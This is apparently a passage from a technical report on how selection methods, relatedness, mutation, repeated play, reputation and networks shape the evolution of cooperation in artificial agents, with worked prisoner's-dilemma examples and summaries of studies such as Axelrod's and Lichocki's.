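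On two question-answering benchmarks, the method beat the closest earlier one in every category except open-domain questions on one of the benchmarks. The largest gains came on questions that require combining several pieces of information, where its F1, a measure of answer accuracy, was 6.7 and 3.2 points higher.

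## Choosing the selection method and how strongly it selects

Once every agent has a score, the designer has to decide how scores determine the number of offspring. Most of the calculations so far used proportionate selection. In the running example, a different selection method can change which type wins, even if the payoffs and the way agents meet stay the same.

### Five ways to pick parents

Lichocki and colleagues compared the five methods they considered most common:

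- **Proportionate:** the program draws parents with probability proportional to their scores.
- **Rank:** it sorts the agents and draws them with probability proportional to their rank, where the lowest score has rank 1. Agents with equal scores share a rank.
- **Truncation-proportionate:** it discards all but the best fraction *t* of the population, then draws survivors in proportion to their scores.
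- **Truncation-uniform:** it makes the same cut, but gives all survivors an equal chance.
- **Tournament:** it picks *s* agents at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full.

The four agents from the first section, which scored 4, 3, 1 and 0, are a convenient test because these are also the four possible scores in the running game, from 4 for a defector that exploits a cooperator down to 0 for the cooperator it exploits. With one agent at each score, the expected numbers of offspring are:

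| Method | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rank | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Truncation-proportionate, best half | 2.29 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation-uniform, best half | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Tournaments of two | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tournaments of five | 3.05 | 0.82 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |

A smaller *t* or a larger *s* makes selection stronger. The methods also differ in which score differences affect the number of offspring. Under uniform truncation, a defector that exploits a cooperator has no more offspring than an agent in a cooperating pair, because both are selected. In tournaments of five, the defector has almost four times as many.

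### When each type can invade

Suppose again that an agent meets its own type a fraction *r* of the time and a random partner otherwise, and that it has only one partner per generation. For an infinite population, Lichocki and colleagues worked out when a few cooperators can spread among defectors and when a few defectors can spread among cooperators. The last column applies their conditions to the running game with *B* = 3, *C* = 1 and *r* = 0.35.

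| Method | Cooperators invade if | Defectors invade if | Result at *r* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | *r* > *C*/*B* | *r* < *C*/*B* | cooperators take over |
| Rank | *r* > 1/2 | *r* < 1/2 | defectors take over |
| Truncation-proportionate | *r* > *tC*/*B* | *r* < 1 − *tB*/(*B* + *C*) | both persist (*t* = 0.8) |
| Truncation-uniform | *r* > *t* | *r* < 1 − *t* | depends on the start (*t* = 0.8) |
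| Tournament | *r* > 1/*s* | *r* < 1 − 1/*s* | both persist (*s* = 5) |

*Evolution of division of labor in artificial societies* (Lichocki, 2013) gives the full derivations, two of which are short. Under uniform truncation, consider a population made up almost entirely of defectors. Nearly everyone scores 1, so the cutoff falls among the agents with that score. A rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r*, scores 3 and survives. Otherwise it scores 0 and is discarded. Only a fraction *t* of the population survives, so each survivor has 1/*t* offspring on average. A cooperator's expected number of offspring is therefore *r*/*t*, which is more than 1 when *r* > *t*.

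When defectors are rare, the cutoff for survival falls among the agents that score 3. A defector scores 4 and survives if it meets a cooperator, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. Its expected number of offspring is (1 − *r*)/*t*, so defectors spread when *r* < 1 − *t*.

Tournament selection draws *s* agents for each new agent, so an agent takes part in *s* tournaments per generation on average. A rare cooperator wins nearly all of its tournaments if it has met another cooperator, because few agents score more than 3, and almost none if it has met a defector. If it meets another cooperator with probability *r*, its expected number of offspring is *rs*, which exceeds 1 when *r* > 1/*s*. By the same argument, a rare defector's expected number of offspring is (1 − *r*)*s*.

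At *r* = 0.35, proportionate selection favours cooperators only slightly, since Hamilton's threshold is one third. They rise from 50% to 50.6% of the population in one generation. Rank selection reduces them to 47% over the same generation, and they eventually die out.

With uniform truncation at 0.8, neither type can invade the other. Cooperators spread only when *r* > (*t* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is their share of the population, so they have to start above about 69%, not just in the majority. From an even split, they fall to 42% in one generation and continue to decline. In tournaments of five, each type can invade the other, and the population settles at about 32% cooperators.

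### Why a larger benefit may not help

*B* and *C* don't appear in the conditions for rank selection, uniform truncation or tournaments because these methods use only the order of the scores. That order stays the same as long as the benefit exceeds the cost and the cost is above zero. If helping gave the partner 300 points instead of 3, the four scores would be 301, 300, 1 and 0. At *r* = 0.35, proportionate selection would then strongly favor cooperators, but under rank selection defectors would still take over as fast as before.

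The rank threshold of one half also follows from this. The four scores have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, so helping lowers an agent's own rank by one and raises its partner's by two. Rank selection in effect turns every prisoner's dilemma of this kind into a game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

If making cooperation more valuable has no effect, a designer might wrongly conclude that the agents can't learn to cooperate. On the other hand, adding the same bonus to every agent's score weakens proportionate selection but doesn't affect methods that use only the order of scores.

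The size of the benefit matters again when each agent's score is an average over many partners. Luck in meeting partners then evens out, and a cooperator's average exceeds a defector's whenever *rB* > *C*. With enough partners, nearly every cooperator outranks nearly every defector, so Hamilton's threshold applies again under all five methods. In the running game at *r* = 0.35, this would take thousands of partners per agent because the average scores differ by only 0.05. With a benefit of 300, far fewer would be enough.

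### Testing the conditions

Lichocki and colleagues tested the conditions with the one-gene agents described earlier. They ran 11 treatments: proportionate selection, rank selection, both kinds of truncation at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and tournaments of two, three and five. In each treatment they combined 40 benefits, from 1.1 to 5, with 51 levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1. The cost was always 1. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 673,200 runs. They measured cooperation as the average share of cooperators from generation 900 onwards.

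Higher relatedness increased cooperation in all 11 treatments. A larger benefit increased cooperation in the four treatments that selected agents in proportion to their scores, and had no effect in the other seven. In four treatments (rank selection, tournaments of two, and uniform truncation at 0.8 and 0.5), populations switched abruptly from defectors to cooperators as relatedness rose. In the remaining treatments the transition was gradual, in most cases because cooperators and defectors coexisted over a range of relatedness.

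The results matched the predictions closely, with small exceptions. Under uniform truncation at 0.8, for example, cooperation evolved at a relatedness of 0.78. Mutation had kept a few cooperators in the population, and under uniform truncation cooperation needs less relatedness to evolve as cooperators become more common. If cooperators make up 10% of the population and half of all agents survive truncation, the threshold is 0.44 instead of 0.5.

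All the runs began with only defectors, so they tested whether cooperation could start but not whether it would last once established. This matters most for uniform truncation at 0.8. According to the formulas, a population of cooperators can resist defectors with that setting at any relatedness above 0.2, but the runs could not confirm this.

When only the best 20% could reproduce, populations were unstable at relatedness (*r*) between 0.25 and 0.5. Lichocki and colleagues' formula for uniform truncation predicts lasting swings even in an infinite population, but only below *r* = 0.4. At *r* = 0.35, it predicts that cooperators alternate between about 19% and 46% of the population. When they are at 46%, many defectors find someone to exploit and take about four fifths of the places among the parents. The next generation is mostly defectors with few cooperators to exploit, so cooperating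 pairs win back nearly half the places. Chance has more influence when there are few parents, and it probably explains the instability above *r* = 0.4, though Lichocki and colleagues attribute the instability across the whole range to it.

### Mixtures that selection fails to find

Designers sometimes use evolution to find the equilibrium of a game. In many games this is a Nash equilibrium with a mixture of types that score equally on average, and no agent would gain by switching type. Proportionate selection can settle at such a mixture because it responds to average scores.

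*A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005) compared fitness-proportional selection with six other methods in simple games whose equilibrium is a stable mixture of strategies. Five of the six always failed to reach the equilibrium: truncation, linear ranking, tournaments, and two schemes that keep a fixed number of the best agents, one choosing only from the offspring and the other from parents and offspring together. Under these methods, the populations settled at proportions with no basis in the game, cycled, or behaved chaotically. The sixth, Boltzmann selection, which weights each agent by an exponential function of its score, reached the equilibrium only when selection was weak enough.

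The variant of the running game in which paired cooperators each lose half a point illustrates how this can happen. At *r* = 0.45, proportionate selection leads to about 45% cooperators, where both types score the same on average. Uniform truncation that keeps the best half leads the same population to about 91% cooperators. At that point, defectors average 2.5 points and cooperators 2.375, but defectors don't spread. Their average is high because some of them score 4, and under uniform truncation a score of 4 brings no more offspring than the 2.5 that each member of a cooperating pair gets.

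If agents have so many partners that all members of a type get the same score, the result is even less stable. At 44% cooperators, cooperators score slightly more than defectors, so they all survive the cut and make up 88% of the next generation. At 46%, they score slightly less, so defectors take every place among the survivors and cooperation disappears in one generation. Selection is equally strong whether the difference in score is large or tiny, so the population overshoots the equilibrium instead of approaching it.

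In *The influence of evolutionary selection schemes on the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Van Bragt, van Kemenade and La Poutré (2000) studied a game in which agents meet repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier moves. The level and stability of cooperation both depended on the selection method and its strength. They also compared schemes in which offspring replaced all the parents, schemes in which good parents could stay, and intermediate schemes in which parents had a maximum lifespan.

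Replacement made little difference to Lichocki and colleagues' one-gene agents, but it can matter a great deal on networks, where an agent's offspring take neighbouring positions. *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion* summarises earlier work comparing two rules. Under the first, an agent reproduces and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. Under the second, an agent dies and its neighbours then compete for the empty place. The network does not help cooperation under the first rule.

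### Chance in a finite population

The invasion conditions assume an infinite population. In a finite one, an agent may have no offspring despite a good score, or several despite a poor one. Biologists call the resulting random change drift. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over, but not necessarily the one selection favours. A single mutant's fixation probability is the probability that its descendants take over the whole population. If behaviour has no effect on reproduction, every agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of the future population, so this probability is 1/*N* in a population of *N*.

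The standard model is the Moran process. At each step, the program picks one agent to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness, and one at random to die. The number of mutants can therefore change by at most one. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cancer research, gives the fixation probability of a single mutant as

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ Πᵢ *Tᵢ*⁻/*Tᵢ*⁺),

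where *Tᵢ*⁺ and *Tᵢ*⁻ are the probabilities that the number of mutants goes from *i* to *i* + 1 or to *i* − 1. The product covers every *i* from 1 to *j*, and the sum every *j* from 1 to *N* − 1.

Modellers often control the strength of selection by setting fitness to e^(β × score). When β is 0, scores have no effect, and a larger β makes each point count more. *Evolution analysis of low-carbon cooperation of service providers based on Moran process* notes that this exponential form suits both weak and strong selection, whereas adding a small multiple of the score to a constant suits only weak selection.

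The same β appears in models where agents imitate one another instead of reproducing. An agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen other and copies the other's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's score − own score))).

If the other agent scores 1 point more, the probability is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 10. The ratio of *T*⁻ to *T*⁺ is the same as in the Moran process with exponential fitness, so the fixation probabilities are the same too.

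The effect of β depends on the game. For three versions of the running game, the table gives the chance that one cooperator among 99 defectors takes over, calculated from the average scores of the two types. In the third version, when two cooperators play each other, each gets an extra half point.

| β | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.25, extra half point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
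| 1 | practically 0 | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 39% | practically 0 |

With random pairing, cooperators always score less than defectors, so any selection hurts them. At *r* = 0.35 they always score slightly more, and stronger selection makes them less likely to die out by chance. In the third version, cooperators do worse than defectors until they make up a third of the population, and better after that. They can reach that share only by random drift, which strong selection prevents.

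### The one-third rule

The third version falls exactly on the borderline of a result that Nowak and others derived in 2004. The result applies to large populations under weak selection, in games where each type can resist the other once it is common enough. A single mutant is more likely than 1/*N* to take over if its type needs less than a third of the population to gain the advantage.

The third comes from the time a mutant's descendants spend at different levels. For small β, the fixation probability is approximately

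ρ ≈ 1/*N* + (β/*N*²) Σᵢ (*N* − *i*)*dᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is the mutants' average score minus the others' when there are *i* mutants. The weights *N* − *i* are largest when mutants are rare, because every mutant line has to pass through the low numbers and most never get beyond them. The weighted average of the mutants' share is one third. Since scores in these games change in a straight line with that share, comparing the two types at one third is enough.

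In the version with the extra half point, the share that cooperators need falls from 42% at *r* = 0.24 to 33% at *r* = 0.25 and 15% at *r* = 0.27. Weak selection therefore favours a lone cooperator at *r* = 0.27 but not at *r* = 0.24.

Artificial evolution rarely meets the conditions of the one-third rule. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* requires the strength of selection, β, multiplied by the population size to approach zero. In a population of 1,000, β would have to be far below 0.001. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* adds that a similar rule may not hold when population size changes. The rule is mainly useful for interpreting mathematical models, including Traulsen and Nowak's model of groups that split, which defines "favoured" in the same way.

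### How much mutation

Mutation supplies the first cooperators in a population of defectors, but it also keeps turning cooperators into defectors. Mutation has the largest effect when selection between the two types is weak. In the running game at *r* = 0.35 under proportionate selection, a mutation rate of 0.001 leaves about 5% defectors in a large population. A rate of 0.01 leaves 29%, even though cooperators still have the higher average score.

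With two types and equal mutation in both directions, a neutral control would average 50% cooperators over time. A result of 71% is therefore much weaker evidence of selection for cooperation than it might seem, and in a result of 20%, mutation may be the only reason any cooperators remain.

Too little mutation can also be a problem in more complicated agents. In *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020) evolved 1,024 agents that each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 100 rounds per generation. An agent's genes determined how much weight it gave to a neighbour's earlier actions, including whether the neighbour had cooperated with it and with others. After each generation, each agent was replaced by a copy of itself or of a neighbour, with higher scorers more likely to be copied. Each copy then had a fixed probability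 of mutating in one bit of its genome.

| Probability of a mutation per newborn | Result when agents remember one round |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything from little to full cooperation, depending on the first generation |
| 0.05 | high cooperation in all 100 runs |
| 1 | hardly any cooperation |

Without mutation, some populations got stuck with little cooperation, but a mutation probability of 0.05 let them escape. On the square grid, about 90% of agents then cooperated with cooperators, and most of these also defected against defectors. When every newborn had a mutation, useful gene combinations broke down faster than selection could spread them, and defectors of various kinds became the majority.

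Agents with longer memories tolerated more mutation. Agents without memory could not respond to a neighbour's behaviour, and without mutation they quickly evolved to defect. Moderate mutation therefore helped only when there was a better strategy to find. Many theoretical models leave this effect out because they assume mutations are extremely rare. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, for example, assumes that a population never contains more than two strategies at once.

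### When stronger selection helps cooperation

Stronger selection usually helps cooperation if cooperators have the advantage even when they are rare, because it protects the first few from drift and reduces the share of defectors that mutation can maintain. It usually hurts if cooperators gain the advantage only once they are common. A designer can find out which case applies by starting some runs with few cooperators and others with many.

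Truncation and tournaments complicate this advice. Making them stronger lowers the relatedness that rare cooperators need to get started, but it also makes it easier for rare defectors to invade, which keeps cooperation from becoming universal. Lichocki and colleagues found substantial cooperation over a wide range of conditions with truncation at 0.2 and with tournaments of five, and they suggest that cooperation may originate more easily in harsh environments. But under uniform truncation at 0.2, cooperators can keep defectors out only if relatedness is above 0.8.

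A designer could therefore start with strong selection and weaken it later. Suppose *r* is 0.45 and the program uses uniform truncation. If it keeps the best 40%, cooperators can invade a population of defectors and rise to about 73%. If it then switches to keeping the best 80%, cooperators spread further as long as they make up more than about 64% of the population, so they take over completely. Keeping the best 80% from the beginning would leave the defectors in place. Because uniform truncation uses only the order of scores, the schedule should work in the infinite-population model even when the benefit is barely larger than the cost. Lichocki and colleagues kept the method fixed within each run, so their experiments didn't test this schedule.

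## Choosing who meets whom and how often

In the calculations so far, cooperators met one another more often than chance because the program read their genomes and paired them. A designer can also let agents meet repeatedly, show them one another's records, allow them to leave a partner, or give them fixed neighbours. Each agent still keeps its own score and loses 1 point each time it helps. Cooperation can be an advantage anyway if helping brings help in return, or if an agent's neighbours are likely to be of its own type.

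### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two agents play the running game, and after each round they play another with probability *w*. They then play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, and each can decide whether to help based on what the other did before. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

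Leaving out the baseline point, two tit-for-tat players earn *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A defector that meets one of them gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players therefore resist defectors when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to

*w* > *c*/*b*.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives this as the general condition for direct reciprocity, which is cooperation based on repeated encounters between the same two individuals. In the running example, *w* must exceed one third, so an average of just over 1.5 rounds is enough.

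But this only keeps defectors out of an established population. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses a point in the first round with each partner and never gets it back. Without relatedness, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share of the population exceeds *c*(1 − *w*)/[*w*(*b* − *c*)], which in the running game is 50% at *w* = 0.5 and 5.6% at *w* = 0.9. A little relatedness lets it spread even when rare. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat players need *r* above about 0.05, whereas cooperators that meet only once need *r* above one third.

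Nowak notes that tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly, because a single accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two thirds in the running game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it did well and switches otherwise. According to Nowak, tit-for-tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it.

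Agents can also exploit a known ending. Defection in the last round can't be punished, and once everyone defects there, the same is true of the round before. Drawing the number of rounds at random prevents this. Unconditional cooperators are a less obvious danger. When there are no defectors, they score as well as tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by drift, and defectors can then exploit them.

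### Reciprocity and exploitation in Axelrod's runs

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested whether evolution would find reciprocal strategies without help. Tit-for-tat had won both of his earlier computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy's results against just eight entries from the second tournament were enough to predict how well it would do against the whole field. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), Axelrod used these eight as fixed opponents for an evolving population of 20 strategies.

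Each agent had 64 genes, one for every possible history of the last three rounds, and each gene determined whether the agent cooperated or defected after that history. Six more genes supplied an imaginary history for the opening moves. Agents played 151 rounds against each opponent, and a run lasted 50 generations. With only three rounds of memory, they could not count to 151 and so could not exploit the fixed ending.

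Axelrod ran this simulation 40 times from random genomes. In most runs the agents came to resemble tit-for-tat, matching its choices 95% of the time. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, defected after an unprovoked defection, and resumed cooperating once the other player did.

In 11 runs, however, the typical agent scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. These agents defected on the first move and sometimes the second, then used the opponent's response to work out whether they could exploit that opponent. They could exploit one of the eight opponents. With most of the others, they made up for their early defections and went on to cooperate.

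Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere. They would have lost their advantage if the opponent they exploited could have died out. A designer who tests agents against a fixed panel of partners prevents weak partners from dying out, and may select for skill at finding the weakest one.

In ten further runs, the agents played one another instead. Cooperation typically fell for the first 10 or 20 generations, because few agents responded to cooperation and defecting was the best reply to those that did not. Then some agents began to reciprocate and did well with one another. As they spread, average scores recovered.

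This recovery is not guaranteed. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), evolution set the probabilities with which agents cooperated after each outcome. Populations ended up either cooperating or defecting, depending on the mutation rate, the replacement rate and how much agents remembered.

### Extortion and generosity

Repeated play also allows a subtler kind of exploitation than plain defection. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores. They called these strategies "zero-determinant", after the algebra in the proof. An extortionate strategy of this kind ensures that its user's gain over the mutual-defection score is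 a fixed multiple of the partner's gain over that score.

Suppose an agent in the running game cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after only it cooperated, 0.5 after only its partner cooperated, and never after mutual defection. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point per round. Against a partner that always cooperates, this agent averages 3.29 points and the partner 2.14, so the agent gains twice as much as its partner relative to mutual defection. The partner can't improve its score by retaliating against this extortioner, because any change that lowers the extortioner's gain also lowers the partner's.

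In Press and Dyson's numerical experiments, an opponent that adjusted its behaviour in small steps to raise its own score always ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner. The reverse happened in 11 of Axelrod's runs, where the evolving agents exploited a fixed opponent.

The result depends on the extortioner staying fixed while its partner adapts. In an evolving population extortioners also meet each other, and then both settle into mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared them with generous strategies, which cooperate fully with cooperators but accept a larger loss than their partner whenever cooperation breaks down. For example, an agent could always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and do so with probability 0.3 after it alone helped, 0.9 after only its partner helped, and 0.2 after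 mutual defection. The long-run scores per round are:

| Score of | against an extortioner | against a generous agent | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| an extortioner | 1.00 | 2.14 | 1.00 |
| a generous agent | 1.57 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| a defector | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

The generous agent never outscores its partner. In a population of two, its partner is also its only rival, so an extortioner wins by 2.14 to 1.57. But in a population of three extortioners and one generous agent, the extortioners mostly meet each other and average 1.38, while the generous agent still gets 1.57. Once generous agents are common, they earn about 3 each, and a lone extortioner gets 2.14.

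Stewart and Plotkin's simulations used the same benefit and cost as the game used throughout this report. When they allowed only zero-determinant strategies, populations of 100 that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy with one round of memory, selection favoured extortion in very small populations. Larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

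Generosity has limits, though. Under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of *N* resists every alternative if χ, the partner's loss divided by the generous agent's, is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1). Both losses are measured from the score for mutual cooperation. The partner of the generous agent in the table loses 0.6 times as much as the agent does, which is enough in populations of eight or more. In very large populations, the partner still has to lose at least half as much as the agent.

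Having more players in each game favours extortion. In *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021), generous strategies needed larger populations to dominate as the number of players rose from two to five. With ten players, they died out at every population size from 10 to 1,000. One likely reason is that an agent in a large group can't punish one defector without punishing everyone else.

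### Signals that others can copy

An extortioner would do better if it could recognise other extortioners and cooperate with them. *The Art of War* cites Adami and Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can succeed if they can identify their opponents.

Evolution can produce such recognition on its own. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied 164 strategies for the repeated game, including some they had evolved. Some of the strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening series of moves that identifies copies of the same strategy.

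A handshake lets agents avoid cooperating with strangers, but a mutant can perform it and then defect. If its partner cooperates unconditionally after the handshake, the mutant gets 4 points per round instead of 3 and spreads. The marker for helpers, covered in the discussion of relatedness, has the same weakness. Agents can limit the damage by continuing to watch what their partner does after the handshake. Even then, the best strategy depends on the opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

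### Robots that could remember but did not reciprocate

Axelrod's agents evolved reciprocity within a few dozen generations, but reciprocity is rare among animals other than humans. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, suspected that reciprocity evolves too easily in abstract models. They simulated pairs of robots that foraged together and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot changed colour and eventually broke free, but it broke free five times faster if its partner came and stayed beside it. Without help, a robot spent about half its time stuck, but helping left the partner less time to forage.

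The robots initially had no memory. André and Nolfi paired each robot either with a clone or with random partners, and ran ten populations of 100 robots for 500 generations in each condition. As a baseline, they measured how often the best robots freed a partner by accident when they could not see it. Clones helped about four times as often as this baseline. Robots with random partners helped less than a sixth as often as the baseline, so they were avoiding stuck partners, perhaps because collisions could trap them too.

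Next, André and Nolfi gave robots paired with strangers an extra input that recorded how often their partner had helped them. After 2,000 generations in ten populations, the robots still hardly helped, and the input did not affect how much they helped. Reciprocity had seemed possible because the pairs stayed together for a whole trial.

The neural network was capable of reciprocity, since André and Nolfi obtained an efficient reciprocator within 1,500 generations when they rewarded robots for helping only if the memory input was high. Reciprocators did badly when they were very rare among selfish robots but spread once they were common enough. When André and Nolfi added about one ready-made reciprocator to the population per generation, all 15 runs maintained reciprocity and fairly high levels of helping.

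Reciprocity was difficult to evolve in small steps. Robots that had begun to help conditionally did it badly. Some paid so much attention to their partner that they neglected to eat, while others collided with it and got stuck. Selection could not refine these early attempts because there were no competent reciprocators to reward them.

André and Nolfi also bred 62 reciprocating genomes that were as similar as possible to a selfish one. These differed from it at 25 positions on average, and the closest differed at 15. They conclude that at least 15 mutations were necessary, although their search could have missed a shorter route.

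In the abstract game, by contrast, an agent that remembers one round needs only three changes to go from always defecting to tit-for-tat. It has to cooperate in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after rounds in which only its partner cooperated. When André and Nolfi assumed that one mutation could turn a selfish robot into their reciprocator, a mathematical model using the robots' measured scores predicted that cooperation would predominate in large populations.

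Starting with robots that always helped did not produce reciprocity, because helping declined before it could become conditional. Pairing robots with clones half the time for 1,000 generations, and then only with strangers, did not produce it either. André and Nolfi don't claim that reciprocity can never evolve in such a system. But a designer who wants it is probably better off seeding the population with reciprocators, or rewarding conditional help directly at first, than just adding memory and waiting for reciprocity to evolve.

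### Helping agents with a good record

When agents rarely meet the same partner twice, they can use what others know about a stranger. Nowak calls this indirect reciprocity. It can support cooperation only when *q*, the probability of knowing someone's reputation, is greater than *c*/*b*.

To see why, suppose everyone helps unless they know that their partner is a defector. An agent in this population gets *b* − *c* per encounter, while a defector gets *b* whenever its partner doesn't know its reputation, or *b*(1 − *q*) on average. The helpers therefore do better when *q* > *c*/*b*. The share of such helpers needed for their strategy to start spreading has the same formula as for tit-for-tat, with *q* in place of *w*.

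For example, in a population split evenly between these helpers and defectors, with *q* at 0.8 and the baseline point included, a helper averages 1.9 points and a defector 1.3. Proportionate selection then raises the helpers' share to 59% in one generation. Cardoso and colleagues' simulated agents also came to cooperate mostly with cooperators, but they met the same neighbours repeatedly, so those runs don't isolate the effect of reputation.

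The calculation assumes that the record correctly identifies defectors. If the record shows only whether an agent helped last time, refusing to help a defector looks the same as defecting. Agents could also learn to help only when observed, or to spread false reports. A program can prevent both by recording every interaction itself.

### Leaving a bad partner

A designer can instead let agents choose whom to play with. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010) modelled agents that either imitated their partners or changed their social ties. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* points out that earlier network models let agents change their strategy but not their partners.

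A small example shows how leaving can help. Suppose half of a large population cooperates and half defects. After every round, each pair that includes a defector splits up, and one in ten cooperating pairs splits by chance. Agents without partners then pair up at random.

Most cooperators end up in lasting pairs, so the pool of free agents consists mainly of defectors. Once the proportions settle, cooperators play 76% of their rounds with other cooperators, while defectors play only 24% of theirs with cooperators. Although agents are paired at random, relatedness is about 0.52, well above the running game's threshold of one third. Cooperators average 2.28 points per round and defectors 1.72.

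If cooperators are rare, they seldom find each other. In this example they need to make up about 9% of the population before they can spread. Defectors also benefit from being able to leave a partner, since they can find another victim at once. Making agents wait some rounds for a new partner would reduce this advantage, because defectors change partners much more often.

### Keeping the same neighbours

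Agents don't need memory or a choice of partners if offspring stay close to their parents. Cooperators then tend to have other cooperators as neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied agents in a fixed network who help all of their *k* neighbours or none of them, at a cost of *c* per neighbour. At each step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring. Selection favours cooperation if

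*b*/*c* > *k*.

As in Traulsen and Nowak's model of splitting groups, a lone cooperator's descendants are therefore more likely than a neutral mutant's to take over the population.

With a ratio of 3, the running game meets the condition on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four. Suppose a block of cooperators sits next to a block of defectors on a ring. Leaving out baseline points, a cooperator inside its block scores 4 and one at the edge scores 1, while a defector at the edge scores 3 and one further in scores 0. Whichever of the two players at the edge dies, the cooperator competing to replace it outscores the defector, by 4 to 3 if a cooperator died and by 1 to 0 if a defector died.

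The network doesn't help if agents reproduce first and their offspring replace a neighbour. Only the two agents at the boundary then matter, and the defector outscores the cooperator 3 to 1. Ohtsuki and colleagues also found that when an agent either keeps its own strategy or imitates a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to their scores, the requirement rises to *b*/*c* > *k* + 2, which the running game fails to meet even on a ring. A designer who picks an update rule for convenience can therefore lose the benefit of the network.

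The rule assumes weak selection and a population much larger than *k*. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, cooperation needed a benefit somewhat above the predicted threshold, and the gap was smaller with 500 agents. The rule was least accurate in highly connected networks where agents had different numbers of neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces *k* with an "effective degree" for networks where ties vary in strength but each agent's ties have the same total strength.

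### Programs that could steal energy

A recent experiment seems to contradict the result that cooperators need some way to meet one another. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with a population of 16,384 short programs of random machine code. Paired programs shared memory, spent energy on every instruction, and could reproduce only by writing their own code over their partner's. They could also steal energy from their partner, but a fifth of it was lost in the transfer. Stealing raised a program's energy whatever its partner did, just as defecting raises a player's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma.

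The self-replicating programs that evolved mostly avoided stealing, even though they met random partners and had no memory of past encounters. In further tests that made stealing easier to evolve and varied its efficiency, thieves averaged about a fifth of the population.

Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to examine why. Defectors took over when the energy left after an interaction determined who reproduced, but cooperators took over when the program determined this before the interaction. In one version of the second case, the winner copied itself onto its partner before the two interacted, so every interaction was between two agents of the same type. Although the pairing was random, relatedness was 1 by the time the agents interacted, so this version is not an exception to Hamilton's rule.

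Fixed neighbours made more difference when conditions were harder. When every program received the same energy, programs rarely stole, whether they met random partners or only their four nearest neighbours on a grid, although more complex programs evolved on the grid. When some places supplied more energy than others, randomly paired programs stayed simple and short of energy, while programs on the grid evolved to be complex and kept more of their energy. Programs on the grid also solved more arithmetic tasks that rewarded both partners.

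In this experiment, "cooperation" means only that a program doesn't steal its partner's energy. The program may still erase its partner's code.

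## What it would mean to select for an unselfish disposition

Pairing agents by type, giving them fixed neighbours or showing them one another's records can all make helping spread. A designer may also want an agent that pursues other agents' success for its own sake, and so keeps helping in situations that selection never covered. A familiar objection is that selection cannot produce such an agent. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." The argument is that selection keeps whatever leaves more copies, so anything it keeps must be selfish underneath.

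### Two meanings of altruism

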